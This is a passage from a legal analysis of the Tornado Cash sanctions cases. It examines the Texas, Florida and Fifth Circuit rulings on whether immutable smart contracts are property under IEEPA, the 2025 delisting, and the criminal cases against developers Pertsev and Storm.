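The lawyers were right about that difference, but it probably wouldn't have helped their clients much. They acknowledged that the job advertisements and the developers' fund might be evidence of a smaller group that OFAC could have listed. OFAC could then have issued a new listing of only the developers and the active voters, who would still have received relayer fees.

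The lawyers also said OFAC contradicted itself by defining Tornado Cash by its members and then announcing that it had designated none of them. They said OFAC had never done this before. Pitman answered that OFAC routinely lists organisations without listing their owners or officers. His answer is persuasive because sanctions law treats a company and its shareholders as separate targets, so OFAC can list only the company.

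### Relayer fees as an interest

Pitman held that the smart contracts were property because they were a kind of contract, comparable to a vending machine. He then considered whether Tornado Cash had an interest in them. OFAC's regulations define an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect". Pitman noted that the Supreme Court had also read "any interest" broadly in *Regan v. Wald*, a 1984 case about travel to Cuba.

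Pitman based his finding of an interest on the relayer fees. When a user withdrew money through a relayer, the DAO received TORN tokens, and nearly 84 percent of Tornado Cash transactions used a relayer. Pitman concluded that Tornado Cash had a regular income from the contracts and expected it to continue. He cited *Holy Land Foundation v. Ashcroft*, in which an appeals court held in 2003 that Hamas had an interest in the property of a charity that raised money for it.

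The users' best answer was that a company can profit from something without having an interest in it. Treasury had used the example of a vending machine in which 83 percent of the products were Coca-Cola's. Ainsworth and colleagues asked the court to suppose that somebody else owned the machine and bought the cans. Coca-Cola would earn more when the machine sold more, and would have a reason to send it customers, but would have no property interest in it. They added that Americans who drive increase the profits of sanctioned foreign oil companies, yet nobody thinks those companies have an interest in the driving.

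Pitman did not discuss either example. He answered the general argument that indirect profits are too remote by finding that the DAO's benefits were neither hypothetical nor remote. Tornado Cash had designed the fee system to produce revenue for the DAO, and the DAO claimed the revenue itself. That reasoning would distinguish the DAO from the oil companies, but it does not answer the vending machine example, because a supplier can also arrange to profit directly from equipment it does not own.

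Pitman also did not distinguish the pools, which pay the DAO nothing, from the relayer registry, which collects the fees and which people could still change. The users' lawyers accepted that OFAC might have been able to list the relayer contracts if it had identified a proper foreign party. The fees are therefore strong evidence of an interest in the registry but weaker evidence of one in the pools. The *Holy Land* comparison has a similar weakness, because Hamas stood to receive money that the charity had raised, while the DAO did not expect to receive the deposits in the pools.

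Some withdrawals produced no fee. An American could deposit Ether and later withdraw it to a second wallet without a relayer, and no foreigner would send or receive anything. The DeFi Education Fund (2023) argued in a brief to the appeals court that IEEPA does not cover such transactions. Congress had given the President power over domestic transactions in 1933 but left that power out of IEEPA in 1977. The Supreme Court noted this in a footnote in *Regan v. Wald*, which Pitman had cited for a broad reading of "any interest".

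That history is a good reason to read the statute narrowly, but it does not settle the case. If Tornado Cash has an interest in the pools, even an American who moves money between two wallets is using property in which a foreign party has an interest. The domestic argument therefore works only if the users are right that Tornado Cash has no such interest.

### Why the free-speech claim failed in Texas

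The users argued that the sanctions restricted speech by hindering anonymous donations and discouraging people from publishing code. Pitman held that the sanctions did not implicate the First Amendment.

Pitman agreed that the First Amendment protects donations to social causes, but he found no right to make them through a particular bank or service. The evidence was also weak, since Almeida's statement did not say that he had stopped donating or that he couldn't donate through another service. The users' lawyers cited cases holding that the government can't justify restricting speech in one place by arguing that people can speak elsewhere. Pitman replied that this principle applies mainly to public spaces, and that Tornado Cash was not one.

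The lawyers also argued that no other mixer was an adequate substitute, because none had as many users to hide among. They described mixers correctly, and their point shows that the sanctions made private donation harder. But the plaintiffs still needed a legal rule entitling them to the most effective tool, and Pitman saw none in the cases they cited.

Pitman, of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, held that the listing blocked only transactions in property in which Tornado Cash had an interest. Under the ruling, developers could lawfully analyse the source code and use it to teach, but could not run it to conduct cryptocurrency transactions. The users' lawyers called this distinction puzzling, because the program's only function was to carry out the transactions that OFAC had banned. That is true of the contracts on Ethereum, but not of a copy of the source code in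 a classroom, such as Matthew Green's.

EFF had filed a brief about the listing's effect on programmers, but Pitman noted that none of the six plaintiffs claimed to feel inhibited from using the code. A plaintiff in Green's position would have been better placed to argue that the listing inhibited programmers, at least before OFAC published its September 2022 guidance.

Pitman gave analysis and teaching as examples of what remained legal. He did not mention copying or publishing the code, which OFAC had expressly permitted in FAQ 1076. Treasury was not trying to ban publication, so he did not need to decide whether it could. His ruling supports sanctions that stop people from using a program while its text stays available, but it offers little support for suppressing the text itself.

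The users' appeal concerned the statute, including whether the "purported Tornado Cash entity" had an interest in the contracts, as Blockworks' *Tornado Cash plaintiffs seek appeals after federal court losses* reported. They did not appeal on free speech, so no appeals court ruled on that issue in *Van Loon*.

### What the Florida court added

Wetherell adopted a broader theory of interest than Pitman. He held that TORN holders had an indirect interest in the pools even without the relayer fees, because wider use of the mixer made their tokens more valuable. More deposits make mixing more effective, which in his view makes the service and its token more attractive. He noted that TORN had substantial value before the relayer fees began in March 2022.

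This theory covers withdrawals made without a relayer, which Pitman's may not have covered, but its factual basis is weaker. The users' lawyers in Texas had cited evidence that TORN's price fell as the contracts became more popular. The token's early value might also have come from speculation or hopes of future fees. The theory also has no obvious limit. Many things make investors' assets more valuable, and if every such gain counted as an interest, IEEPA's requirement would exclude very little.

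Coin Center and Doe based their constitutional claim on freedom of association. The Supreme Court has protected groups from having to disclose their members or donors, and the plaintiffs argued that a ban on Tornado Cash similarly exposed donors because Ethereum's ledger is public. Wetherell rejected the comparison, according to extracts from his opinion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Blocking of "Tornado Cash" Cryptocurrency-Related Service Was Legal*. He reasoned that the earlier cases involved government-compelled disclosure, while OFAC had not required any group to disclose its donors.

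The plaintiffs also relied on *Meyer v. Grant*, a 1988 decision that struck down a ban on paying people to collect signatures for ballot initiatives. They read it as barring the government from closing off the most effective means of political discussion. Wetherell answered that *Meyer* was about speech and the plaintiffs had claimed only a right of association. He added that they could still give money to political causes, and organisations could still accept anonymous donations.

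As evidence of alternatives, Wetherell noted that one plaintiff, apparently O'Sullivan, had described Tornado Cash as part of a "regular rotation of privacy tools". That remark is weak evidence about Doe, whose donors had all used Tornado Cash and had stopped giving. Doe's evidence of harm could not have saved the claim, however, because Wetherell had found no right to a particular donation tool. That finding also meant he did not need to ask whether OFAC had a strong enough reason for the restriction. An appeals court vacated his decision in 2025.

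### How far the judges deferred to OFAC

Skadden's *Court Victory for Treasury and Indictment* (2023), a law firm's briefing, placed the Texas ruling in a long line of cases showing great deference to OFAC. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, then in force, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Pitman applied an even more generous standard from earlier sanctions cases. Under that standard, an agency's application of its own regulations in national security matters prevails unless it is "plainly inconsistent" with them. OFAC met this standard easily because its regulations defined property and interest very broadly.

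The users' lawyers argued that Pitman should first have asked whether the statute was unclear. He replied that "interest in property" was ambiguous, but his example concerned only "interest". He used OFAC's definition of "property" too, without separately explaining why that word was unclear. The DeFi Education Fund objected that breaches of IEEPA can be crimes, and that under the appeals court's precedent any doubt about a criminal statute should favour the challengers.

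Wetherell also gave OFAC considerable latitude. Coin Center had accused OFAC of ignoring the recipients of unsolicited payments, the owners of trapped deposits and the effect on private association. It also said OFAC had dropped a policy of listing only people and organisations without explaining why. According to CryptoSlate's *Court dismisses Coin Center’s Tornado Cash lawsuit against US Treasury*, Wetherell found that the listing was consistent with US sanctions policy and that there was evidence of laundering for North Korea. He also accepted that OFAC had considered users' potential losses by offering licences.

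Four weeks after the Florida decision, Treasury asked Congress for "explicit IEEPA authority" to designate blockchain nodes and other elements of cryptocurrency transactions. The next day Wally Adeyemo, the deputy secretary, said Treasury could not rely on statutory definitions that were decades old. The Blockchain Association (2023), an industry group, cited both statements in a brief against the Florida ruling and argued that Treasury should wait for Congress to act. An agency may ask for clearer authority even when it believes it already has enough, so the request is weak evidence about what IEEPA allowed. But it suggests that Treasury saw some risk in relying on the old wording, even after winning twice.

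## November 2024: the Fifth Circuit rules that immutable contracts are not property

Treasury lost the Texas case on 26 November 2024 because of the old wording. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that the immutable contracts were not property, so OFAC had no power to block them. Willett wrote the opinion for a unanimous three-judge panel, which ordered the trial court to grant the six users' motion. Courts rarely find that OFAC has exceeded its statutory powers, according to a briefing by the law firm Sidley, *Fifth Circuit Issues Rare Finding* (2024).

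The judges ruled that the pools were not property, and new evidence about fees or members would not change that, so Treasury could not easily fix the designation. If they had instead found too little evidence of an interest, OFAC could have gathered more and listed Tornado Cash again, as it had in November 2022.

### *Loper Bright* and the end of deference

In June 2024, ten months after Pitman's ruling, the Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves, even if the agency's reading is reasonable. In 2023 Treasury needed to show only that it was reasonable to call a self-running program property, but on appeal it had to show that this was the best reading of IEEPA.

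Willett counted the case as only the fifteenth in the circuit to consider deference to agencies since *Loper Bright*. It was perhaps the first case in which any federal court applied *Loper Bright* to national security, according to *Tornado Cash Whiplash* (2025), an often sarcastic commentary on the ruling by the law firm Troutman.

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly authorise an agency to define a statutory term, and IEEPA lets the President issue "regulations prescribing definitions". Treasury could therefore argue that OFAC's definition of property deserved weight even without *Chevron*. Willett agreed with the users that Pitman had deferred too much, but he did not decide how much weight the definition should get. He ruled that Treasury would lose under either the ordinary meaning of "property" or OFAC's own definition. A later court that gives OFAC more latitude would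 still have to deal with his ruling on OFAC's definition.

Sidley expects judges to keep deferring to OFAC in disputes about facts, such as whether someone used certain funds for a prohibited activity, and about foreign policy risks that courts are poorly placed to judge. *Loper Bright* would probably not have helped the users if they had denied that North Korean hackers used the mixer.

### Ownership, dominion and the right to exclude

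IEEPA does not define property, so Willett looked for what the word ordinarily meant in 1977, when Congress passed the act. He consulted dictionaries from Samuel Johnson's of 1773 to the current edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* and concluded that property is anything that can be owned. The Supreme Court had similarly defined property in 1960 as objects or rights "susceptible of ownership". Treasury's brief also quoted a definition that referred to ownership, so the two sides hardly disagreed up to this point.

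Treasury argued that an owner need not have "absolute dominion", or complete control, over property. Willett accepted this but replied that ownership "at least requires some dominion". He also stressed the right to exclude others, which the Supreme Court has called one of the most essential parts of property. For example, a landlord with a tenant on a long lease has given up much control but can still sell the building and keep strangers out of it.

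No one can alter the pools, remove them or turn a user away. Willett pointed out that they kept running after the listing and that even the North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money.

The pools kept working despite the sanctions, which supports the finding that nobody controls them but proves little about whether they are property. Sanctions can also fail against things that people plainly own, such as an oil tanker that stays out of US authorities' reach. Troutman mocked this part of the opinion for jumping from the fact that the software kept working to the conclusion that OFAC could not sanction it.

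*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) studied transactions on Ethereum and two other blockchains and found a sharp and lasting fall in the mixer's volume and in the diversity of its users after the listing. OFAC could deter people from using the pools even though it could not close them. Willett's conclusion therefore has to rest on the lack of dominion and exclusion, which does not depend on the sanctions having failed.

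The word "capable" also matters, because Willett held that nobody could own the pools, not just that the developers had abandoned them. A chair left on the pavement has no owner, but a passer-by can become its owner by taking it home. Nobody can take over a pool this way, because its code gives no one any special powers.

He contrasted the pools, which no developer can disable, with mutable contracts, which he thought people could own in at least one sense. Developers can disconnect a mutable contract so that no one on Ethereum can use it, which means they could comply if OFAC blocked it.

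### Patents, copyrights and the power to exclude

Treasury also relied on OFAC's regulations, which list kinds of property and end with "any other property". Willett noted that people can own everything on the list, including money, mortgages, debts and deeds. Under a standard rule of interpretation, general words at the end of a list cover only things similar to the specific ones before them. He concluded that "any other property" must also be ownable, and that putting "any" before a noun does not change what the noun means.

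Treasury compared the contracts to patents and copyrights, which are on the list. Nobody can physically enclose an invention or a novel, but the law treats patents and copyrights as property, and their owners profit from them. Treasury argued that Tornado Cash likewise profited from the contracts that did its mixing.

Willett answered that Treasury had confused interest with property, and that the comparison failed in any case because Tornado Cash did not profit from the pools. The relayer fees came through the registry, which is mutable. Treasury had shown no evidence that any foreign national had locked tokens to receive the fees, or that Tornado Cash itself received them. This reading of the record is much less favorable to Treasury than that of Pitman, who had found that the DAO earned a regular income. It would help anyone who later disputes the foreign interest, but it has little bearing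 on whether the contracts are property, since a patent that has never earned money is still property.

His other answer is central to the case. Patents and copyrights are intangible, but somebody owns the right to their "protections and benefits", and he found no such owner for the immutable contracts. A novelist cannot recall the copies that readers have bought or physically prevent a stranger from photocopying one, but can sue the stranger, license the book to a film studio or sell the copyright. Because the law gives the novelist the power to exclude others, the rights in the book can be owned even though the novelist cannot control every copy.

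Willett did not ask whether anyone held a copyright in the Tornado Cash source code. Open-source developers commonly keep their copyright and license the code to everyone. On his reasoning such a copyright would be property, and OFAC might be able to block its sale or licensing if a listed party had an interest in it. But that would not have helped Treasury against these users, because a copyright is mainly a right to stop people from copying or adapting a text, and the users wanted to send Ether to a program that was already running.

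Treasury also faced a procedural obstacle. Under a 1943 Supreme Court decision, an agency must defend its action in court on the grounds it gave at the time, and Treasury had not mentioned patents or copyrights in the memorandum that set out its evidence for the listing.

### The vending machine without an owner

OFAC's definition of property also covers "contracts of any nature whatsoever". Pitman had agreed with Treasury that the smart contracts were unilateral contracts, in which one side makes an open offer and the other accepts by doing something. Someone who advertises a reward for a lost dog makes such an offer, and whoever returns the dog accepts it. Pitman thought a vending machine worked the same way, since the customer accepts the owner's offer by putting in money.

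Willett objected that even a unilateral contract needs two parties. A company that runs a mixer can offer to mix deposits, take custody of a customer's Ether and pay it out to another account. The customer then has a contract with the company, and the software only carries it out. But a user who deposits Ether in an immutable pool deals with "just software code", so there is no second party.

He gave a similar reply about the vending machine. Its owner can restock, move or destroy it, or turn it off to withdraw the offer to sell. Tornado Cash cannot "unplug" the pools, and it could not keep North Korea out even if it wanted to.

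Willett added that if the developers had ever made an offer, they revoked it in 2020 by making the code unchangeable. This argument is less convincing, because the ceremony removed the developers' power to withdraw the pools and users could still deposit as before. That looks more like making an offer permanent than revoking it. But Treasury would still have had to explain what the developers were promising after 2020, since the pools worked without them and depositors needed nothing more from them.

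Treasury cited state laws, including one in Tennessee, under which a contract remains valid even if the parties use a smart contract to carry it out. Willett read these laws as covering agreements between two willing parties. For example, two people who make a bet can use a smart contract to pay the winner. Their bet is a contract because they both agreed to it, and the laws do not make the program a party to it.

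### Tools and services

Finally, Treasury argued that the pools were "services of any nature whatsoever", another item on OFAC's list. It used the definition of a service in *Black's Law Dictionary*, a useful act that benefits someone else, usually for a fee. Willett quoted the same dictionary's explanation that such a service takes the form of "human effort, such as labor, skill, or advice". The pools involve no human effort by an operator and do nothing until a user makes a deposit or enters a key. He classed them as tools that people use to perform a service.

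He also held that Tornado Cash did not own whatever service the pools provided. A client may own the right to a lawyer's services, he wrote, but does not own the lawyer. The analogy is awkward because people do own most tools, but it repeats the main point that OFAC had to identify something that somebody owned.

Treasury responded on 13 December 2024 in a brief to the Eleventh Circuit, which was considering Coin Center's case from Florida. According to Troutman, Treasury argued that a service does not need human effort, and warned that if OFAC could not sanction Tornado Cash, it might be unable to sanction any automated software or related services.

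Treasury was probably right that a service need not involve human effort. A currency exchange can complete a trade without any employee touching it, and its customers would still say it had provided a service. If every transaction needed a person's labour, the word "service" would exclude much of modern finance. But the wider warning does not follow, because the exchange has an owner who can close accounts and switch off the computers. Willett's ownership test would therefore still let OFAC block its property. Nearly all automated software has someone with that kind of power over it.

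### What the court did not decide

The court left four questions from the case unanswered:

- whether Tornado Cash is an entity that OFAC can list;
- whether Tornado Cash has an interest in the immutable contracts;
- whether the listing violated the First Amendment;
- whether OFAC can block mutable contracts, such as the relayer registry.

Lawyers disagreed about what the ruling meant for mutable contracts. The appeal concerned only the immutable contracts, and Willett discussed the mutable ones for comparison, but Sidley wrote that the court had upheld the sanctions on them. Levin and colleagues more accurately wrote that OFAC may still be able to sanction mutable contracts because people might control and own them.

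The judges also had no reason to consider a ban on publishing the source code, because OFAC had permitted publication since September 2022. Willett mentioned that permission without examining it.

The ruling was about property, so it did not clearly require OFAC to remove the organisation from the SDN list. Troutman thought OFAC might keep the name there along with the project's website and wallets. If the developers then deployed a new contract that they could change, the sanctions might apply to it. Troutman also advised users to consider whether their own coins could become blocked property after passing through the pools. That risk seems small for an ordinary donor, because Tornado Cash would need an interest in the donor's money. The ruling did not affect the ban on dealing in the Lazarus Group's property, including its ether, because OFAC had listed the group separately.

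The decision binds courts only in the Fifth Circuit's three states. Judges elsewhere may be less receptive, since the Fifth Circuit has often ruled against federal agencies. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*, another law firm's briefing, placed the decision in a trend that included the court's rejection of Nasdaq's board diversity rule.

### Can people own what nobody controls?

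Willett moved quickly from the fact that nobody can control the pools to the conclusion that nobody can own them. But control and ownership are often separate, as when a thief steals the key to a wallet and controls the coins in it without becoming their rightful owner. *The Property Law of Crypto Tokens* (2023) discusses a British Virgin Islands case about Torque, a collapsed trading platform, in which the court treated control as good evidence of ownership but not as the same thing. The court agreed that whoever holds a private key generally owns the assets it controls, but held that ownership depends on the circumstances of each case.

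A critic could go further and say that people sometimes own things that no one controls. If a satellite's radio fails, its owner can no longer steer it or switch it off, but still owns it. Willett's defenders can reply that the satellite's owner keeps legal rights over it and could object if someone else tried to salvage it. Treasury identified nobody with a comparable right over the pools, and no one could have a court exclude a stranger from them as a trespasser.

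That reply is a good defence of the result, but Willett does not state it clearly in the opinion. He mostly inferred the lack of a legal right from the lack of a technical power. The distinction makes little difference for the pools, because both the right and the power seem to be missing. It would matter for software whose makers cannot recall it but still hold legal rights in it. The passage on patents and copyrights suggests that those rights would count as property even though the makers have lost control of the copies.

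Inverse Condemnation, a blog on property law, accepted the court's reasoning and conclusion but doubted that immutable contracts fit the traditional view of property as a bundle of rights. The doubt is fair, because lawyers developed that view for land and goods, where somebody nearly always holds at least some of the rights. It is little help with a thing over which nobody holds any rights.

The reasoning could also apply well beyond mixers. Steven A. Levy, a New York prosecutor writing in a personal capacity on a *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, applied it to Bitcoin. No one controls the Bitcoin network or can exclude others from it, so Levy concluded that the ruling effectively prevents OFAC from banning Bitcoin under IEEPA. This seems right for the network, but people own the coins themselves, and OFAC can still block those of a listed person.

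Levy's example exposes a difficulty with the test, because Bitcoin's users could change the network if nearly all of them cooperated. Ethereum's users could in principle also agree to run new software that disabled the pools. When Willett wrote that no one can alter an immutable contract, he must have meant that no person or organised group can do so alone. Courts may eventually have to decide how small a group must be before its shared power counts as control, for example when a DAO can change a contract only if most of its thousands of members vote for it.

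### The reward for giving up control

Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* (2025) called the difference between mutable and immutable contracts a "critical technical distinction". The ruling gave that distinction legal consequences that seem to favour the less responsible design. Suppose two mixers are identical except that the developers of one keep a switch that can shut out sanctioned wallets. OFAC can probably block the mixer with the switch if it identifies a foreign owner, but in the Fifth Circuit it cannot block the one that nobody can control. Troutman joked that developers who expect trouble from OFAC should make their contracts immutable as "ceremoniously" as they can.

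Giving up control of a program protects the program much more than its programmers. Money Laundering News' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Designation of Tornado Cash Immutable Smart Contracts* (2024) stressed that the authorities can still pursue people for related conduct, because people are always involved in a technology. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions*, another law firm's briefing, noted that a charge of conspiracy to launder money avoids the property question. US prosecutors had already brought that charge against Roman Storm and Roman Semenov.

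The ruling's defenders consider this division proper. In the trial court, the DeFi Education Fund had argued that blocking immutable contracts punishes a neutral tool instead of the people who misuse it, according to its summary in *Amicus Brief re. Joseph Van Loon v. Department of Treasury*. Willett drew a similar line between the software and the "rogue persons and entities who abuse it". The weakness of this position is that some of those people are thieves in North Korea, where US prosecutors cannot reach them, and Treasury had blocked the tool partly for that reason.

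Immutability should also discourage many developers, because they cannot fix a bug, add a feature or raise a fee once they have locked the code. Tornado Cash's own developers kept the fee-collecting registry mutable. A harder case would be an immutable contract written to send its author a fixed share of every withdrawal. Willett observed that none of Tornado Cash's immutable contracts entitled their creators to any benefit, so he did not have to consider such a contract. OFAC could probably block payments to the author as ordinary money, but the program would still be open to everyone, and under Willett's test it would not be property.

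### Leaving the gap to Congress

Willett acknowledged that his ruling had "real-world downsides". He called OFAC's concerns about money laundering legitimate and noted that IEEPA predates the modern internet. But he thought judges had to uphold the bargain Congress struck "(or mis-struck)", and he described Treasury's reading as an invitation to "judicial lawmaking".

According to Troutman, many observers were alarmed that a technical analysis of software had apparently overridden decades of deference on national security. Some predicted a wave of successful challenges involving new technologies that fit IEEPA badly. Others thought the ruling would change little, because the sanctions had never been able to stop the code. Troutman also described a practical argument for the government, that nobody can rely on Congress to write a sanctions law for every new technology.

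Congress could instead pass a single amendment letting the President prohibit transactions with listed blockchain addresses, whoever owned them, which would cover the pools and most programs like them. Treasury had asked for something similar in November 2023. The practical argument is therefore mainly a complaint that Congress acts slowly, and it does not show that "property" meant anything different in 1977.

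Bracewell (2024), another law firm, thought someone in Congress would probably try to extend OFAC's authority to immutable contracts. Sidley was less sure that the incoming Trump administration would ask for such a law. Trump had often relied on IEEPA in his first term and might want to use it for more tariffs, so he could be reluctant to let Congress reopen the statute.

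## 2025 and 2026: the listing is withdrawn and the developers are prosecuted

Treasury did not appeal to the Supreme Court. On 21 March 2025, almost four months after the ruling, it took Tornado Cash off the SDN list. In its formal notice, OFAC unblocked the organisation, its website and all 90 Ethereum addresses, including those of contracts that people could still change. The Fifth Circuit had ruled only on the immutable contracts, so OFAC could have tried to keep the rest on the list, as Troutman had thought it might.

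Americans could now use Tornado Cash again, but the delisting did little to help the mixer's three founders. A Dutch court had convicted Alexey Pertsev in 2024. US prosecutors had charged Roman Storm, who was awaiting trial, and Roman Semenov, who was still at large.

### Treasury says the case is over

Treasury presented the removal as its own choice. It cited the "novel legal and policy issues" that arise when the government uses financial sanctions against new technology, according to the law firm Steptoe's briefing *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. WorldECR (2025) reported that Treasury also told US persons to "exercise caution" before making transactions that might benefit hackers or North Korea.

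The same day, government lawyers told Pitman, the Texas trial judge, that there was nothing left to decide. Federal courts may rule only on live disputes, and a case is moot once a ruling would no longer affect the parties. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice* (2025) argued that Tornado Cash was "no longer subject to sanctions" and asked for briefs on whether the court still had jurisdiction. The Fifth Circuit had already instructed Pitman to rule for the six users, so he mainly had to enter the judgment.

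The users still wanted that judgment, and on 24 March they urged Pitman to make clear that the listing had been unlawful, according to the chronology in Law360's *Joseph Van Loon et al v. Department of the Treasury et al*. Without a judgment, they could still have cited the appeals court's opinion, but they would have had no order to enforce if OFAC listed the mixer again. They had some reason to worry, since OFAC had already replaced one listing with another during their lawsuit.

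At the end of April 2025, Pitman ruled for the users and permanently barred Treasury from enforcing the sanctions. He held that the case was not moot because the issue was "capable of repetition while evading review", in a passage quoted in Bitcoinist's *Crypto Privacy Victory*. If lifting a measure were enough to end a case, an agency could lift it whenever it was about to lose and impose it again after the judge had closed the case. Pitman noted that Treasury had not promised not to sanction Tornado Cash again.

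He also wrote that the Fifth Circuit's order had required the delisting, which is more doubtful. Fintech and Digital Assets' *Fifth Circuit Overturns OFAC Sanctions Against Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2024) had concluded that the designation of Tornado Cash itself survived the appeal, because the judges never decided whether it was an entity. Whether the order required the delisting would matter if OFAC tried to sanction Tornado Cash again. Pitman was concerned that Treasury might reenact "precisely the same" designation. A new listing that named only the developers, the active voters and the relayer registry would be different, and it is unclear whether his order would prevent it.

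Coin Center had appealed Wetherell's decision in the Florida case to the Eleventh Circuit. If that court had disagreed with the Fifth Circuit, the Supreme Court would have had a reason to step in. But Treasury and Coin Center jointly asked the Eleventh Circuit to end the appeal, according to The Block's *US Appeals Court allows battle over Tornado Cash sanctions to come to an end* (2025). On 3 July 2025 the court vacated Wetherell's decision and told the lower court to dismiss the case, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*.

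Vacating a decision cancels its legal effect, so Wetherell's broad theory of interest no longer supports any judgment, though another judge could still find it persuasive. The appeals court did not say whether he was right.

### Semenov stays on the list

OFAC had put Roman Semenov on the SDN list on 23 August 2023, the day prosecutors unsealed the charges against him and Storm. OFAC accused him of promoting the mixer and making it more anonymous after he learned that the Lazarus Group was using it, according to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business* (2025). WorldECR reported that OFAC also sanctioned Storm, but Willkie mentions only Semenov, and Storm is a US citizen.

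OFAC originally listed Semenov under its sanctions programmes for both hacking and North Korea. In March 2025 it dropped the hacking ground and kept the North Korean one, so his property remained blocked. It gave no reason for the change, but the hacking ground may have depended on his support for Tornado Cash, which was no longer listed.

The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would not help Semenov much. He is a Russian citizen, so he counts as a foreign national, and OFAC lists eight Ethereum addresses as his. If he holds the keys to those wallets, the coins in them are his property in the ordinary sense. Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*, another law firm's briefing, noted that the ruling and the delisting also did not directly affect OFAC's listings of other mixers, such as Blender.io and Sinbad.io.

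### How far the ruling reaches

The Fifth Circuit's reading of "property" binds only the courts in its three states, but it probably has practical force beyond them, because people can usually sue a federal agency in the district where they live. If OFAC listed another immutable program, an affected user in Dallas could sue there and rely on the ruling as binding precedent. The SDN list is also national, so OFAC could not easily keep an address on it for New Yorkers while removing it for Texans.

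Potomac Law expected the decision to encourage others to challenge sanctions, especially where the government's statutory authority is in doubt, but was unsure whether they would succeed. Because Treasury did not appeal, the Supreme Court had no chance to decide whether Willett had read the statute correctly.

In *Learning Resources*, the tariff case of February 2026, the Supreme Court interpreted the verb "regulate" in IEEPA rather than the noun "property", on which Willett's ruling had depended. The majority reasoned that each of the statute's nine verbs authorises a distinct way of sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans who trade with them. It held that tariffs differ from these powers "in kind, not degree", because they raise revenue and the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The majority also noted that IEEPA applies the same verbs to imports and exports. Since the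 Constitution forbids taxes on exports, reading "regulate" to include taxation would make part of the statute unconstitutional.

The Supreme Court's decision that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs does not narrow the power to block property, because blocking raises no revenue. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* also describes the decision as separating the power to regulate imports from the power to tax them. Three days after the decision, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still described IEEPA as allowing the President to "regulate" or "prohibit" imports of certain property. The dispute over what counts as property is unchanged.

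Part of the opinion, which only three justices joined, could matter more for new kinds of sanctions. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the President needs clear authorisation from Congress to exercise a power of great economic and political importance. They gave weight to the fact that no President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs in the statute's first half century. Someone challenging the first sanctions on a new kind of object could make a similar argument.

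That argument would face two difficulties. The doctrine did not have the support of five justices, because Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, the other members of the majority, thought ordinary methods of interpretation were enough. Blocking one program is also a much smaller step than taxing goods from nearly every country.

### The Dutch conviction of Alexey Pertsev

Willett reasoned that nobody could own the pools because nobody could stop them. The Dutch judges in Pertsev's case also accepted that nobody could stop the pools, but they held the developers responsible for choosing to build them that way.

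On 14 May 2024 the district court of Oost-Brabant convicted Pertsev of money laundering and sentenced him to 64 months in prison, as the prosecutor had requested. The judges also refused to return his Porsche and cryptocurrency worth about €1.9 million. According to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the Dutch judiciary's summary, investigators traced $1.2 billion in laundered ether to 36 thefts. The total was $2.2 billion without the restrictive criteria they had used to select the thefts.

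The larger figure is about 31 percent of the $7 billion that Treasury said users had laundered, and it is near the top of the $1.6 billion to $2.3 billion range implied by the Chainalysis and EFF estimates. It covers only ether, and the judges did not rule out that other criminal money had passed through the mixer, but it is further evidence that Treasury's $7 billion was the mixer's total volume.

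Pertsev told the court that he had wanted to meet a growing need for privacy, that users were responsible for any abuse, and that he could not prevent it because of how the technology worked. The judges replied that Tornado Cash was more than a tool for its users, because the program itself did the concealing. They held that it worked as Pertsev and his co-founders had designed it, so its operation was "completely their responsibility", and that if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, "he should have built it in".

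This is a good answer to the claim that he was helpless, because people who build a system with no way to stop it can hardly use that as an excuse later. But it shows only that he was responsible for the design. The judges also had to find that he knew enough about the crimes.

The judges relied partly on chat groups Pertsev took part in, where members discussed ether thefts and deposits of criminal money in Tornado Cash. They also considered it common knowledge that criminals use mixers. They concluded that he had "consciously accepted the significant chance" that the ether came from crime, according to a translation in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*. Under Dutch law that is enough for intent, so the prosecutor did not have to prove that he wanted thieves to use the mixer.

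The weak point is timing, because the developers locked the pools in 2020 and the Lazarus Group's $625 million theft, which the judges called the low point of the affair, happened in March 2022. By the time Pertsev learned of the theft, he had given up control of the pools and could not stop them. The judges gave weight to what he did after giving up control. He kept developing Tornado Cash until his arrest in August 2022, and they found that every step made its users more anonymous. They also faulted him for telling victims and investigators that he could do nothing for them.

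A commentary excerpted in *Kritiek op vonnis in de Tornado Cash-zaak*, on the Dutch criminal law website Bijzonder Strafrecht, argues that this is not precise enough. It says the judges should have established what Pertsev knew about the criminal origin of the money, when he knew it and which of his acts followed. The objection is serious, because an improvement made after a theft may help only later thieves.

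The judges could answer that Pertsev already knew in 2020 that mixers attract criminals, and accepted that risk. On that view, his later work hardly matters, and a developer who published an unstoppable mixer and stopped working on it the next day could also be guilty. The judges did not have to decide that question, because Pertsev kept working on Tornado Cash for two more years.

Pertsev appealed within two days, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* (2024). The court of appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch had not announced a hearing date when the DeFi Education Fund wrote about a Dutch Blockchain Week panel on the case. André Omietanski, general counsel of the software company Aztec Labs, warned on the panel that developers would avoid the Netherlands while the law was unclear.

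### The New York verdict on Roman Storm

Storm was tried in New York in the summer of 2025. All three charges were for conspiracy, so prosecutors had to prove an agreement to commit each crime. On 6 August the jury convicted him of one charge and could not agree on the two more serious ones.

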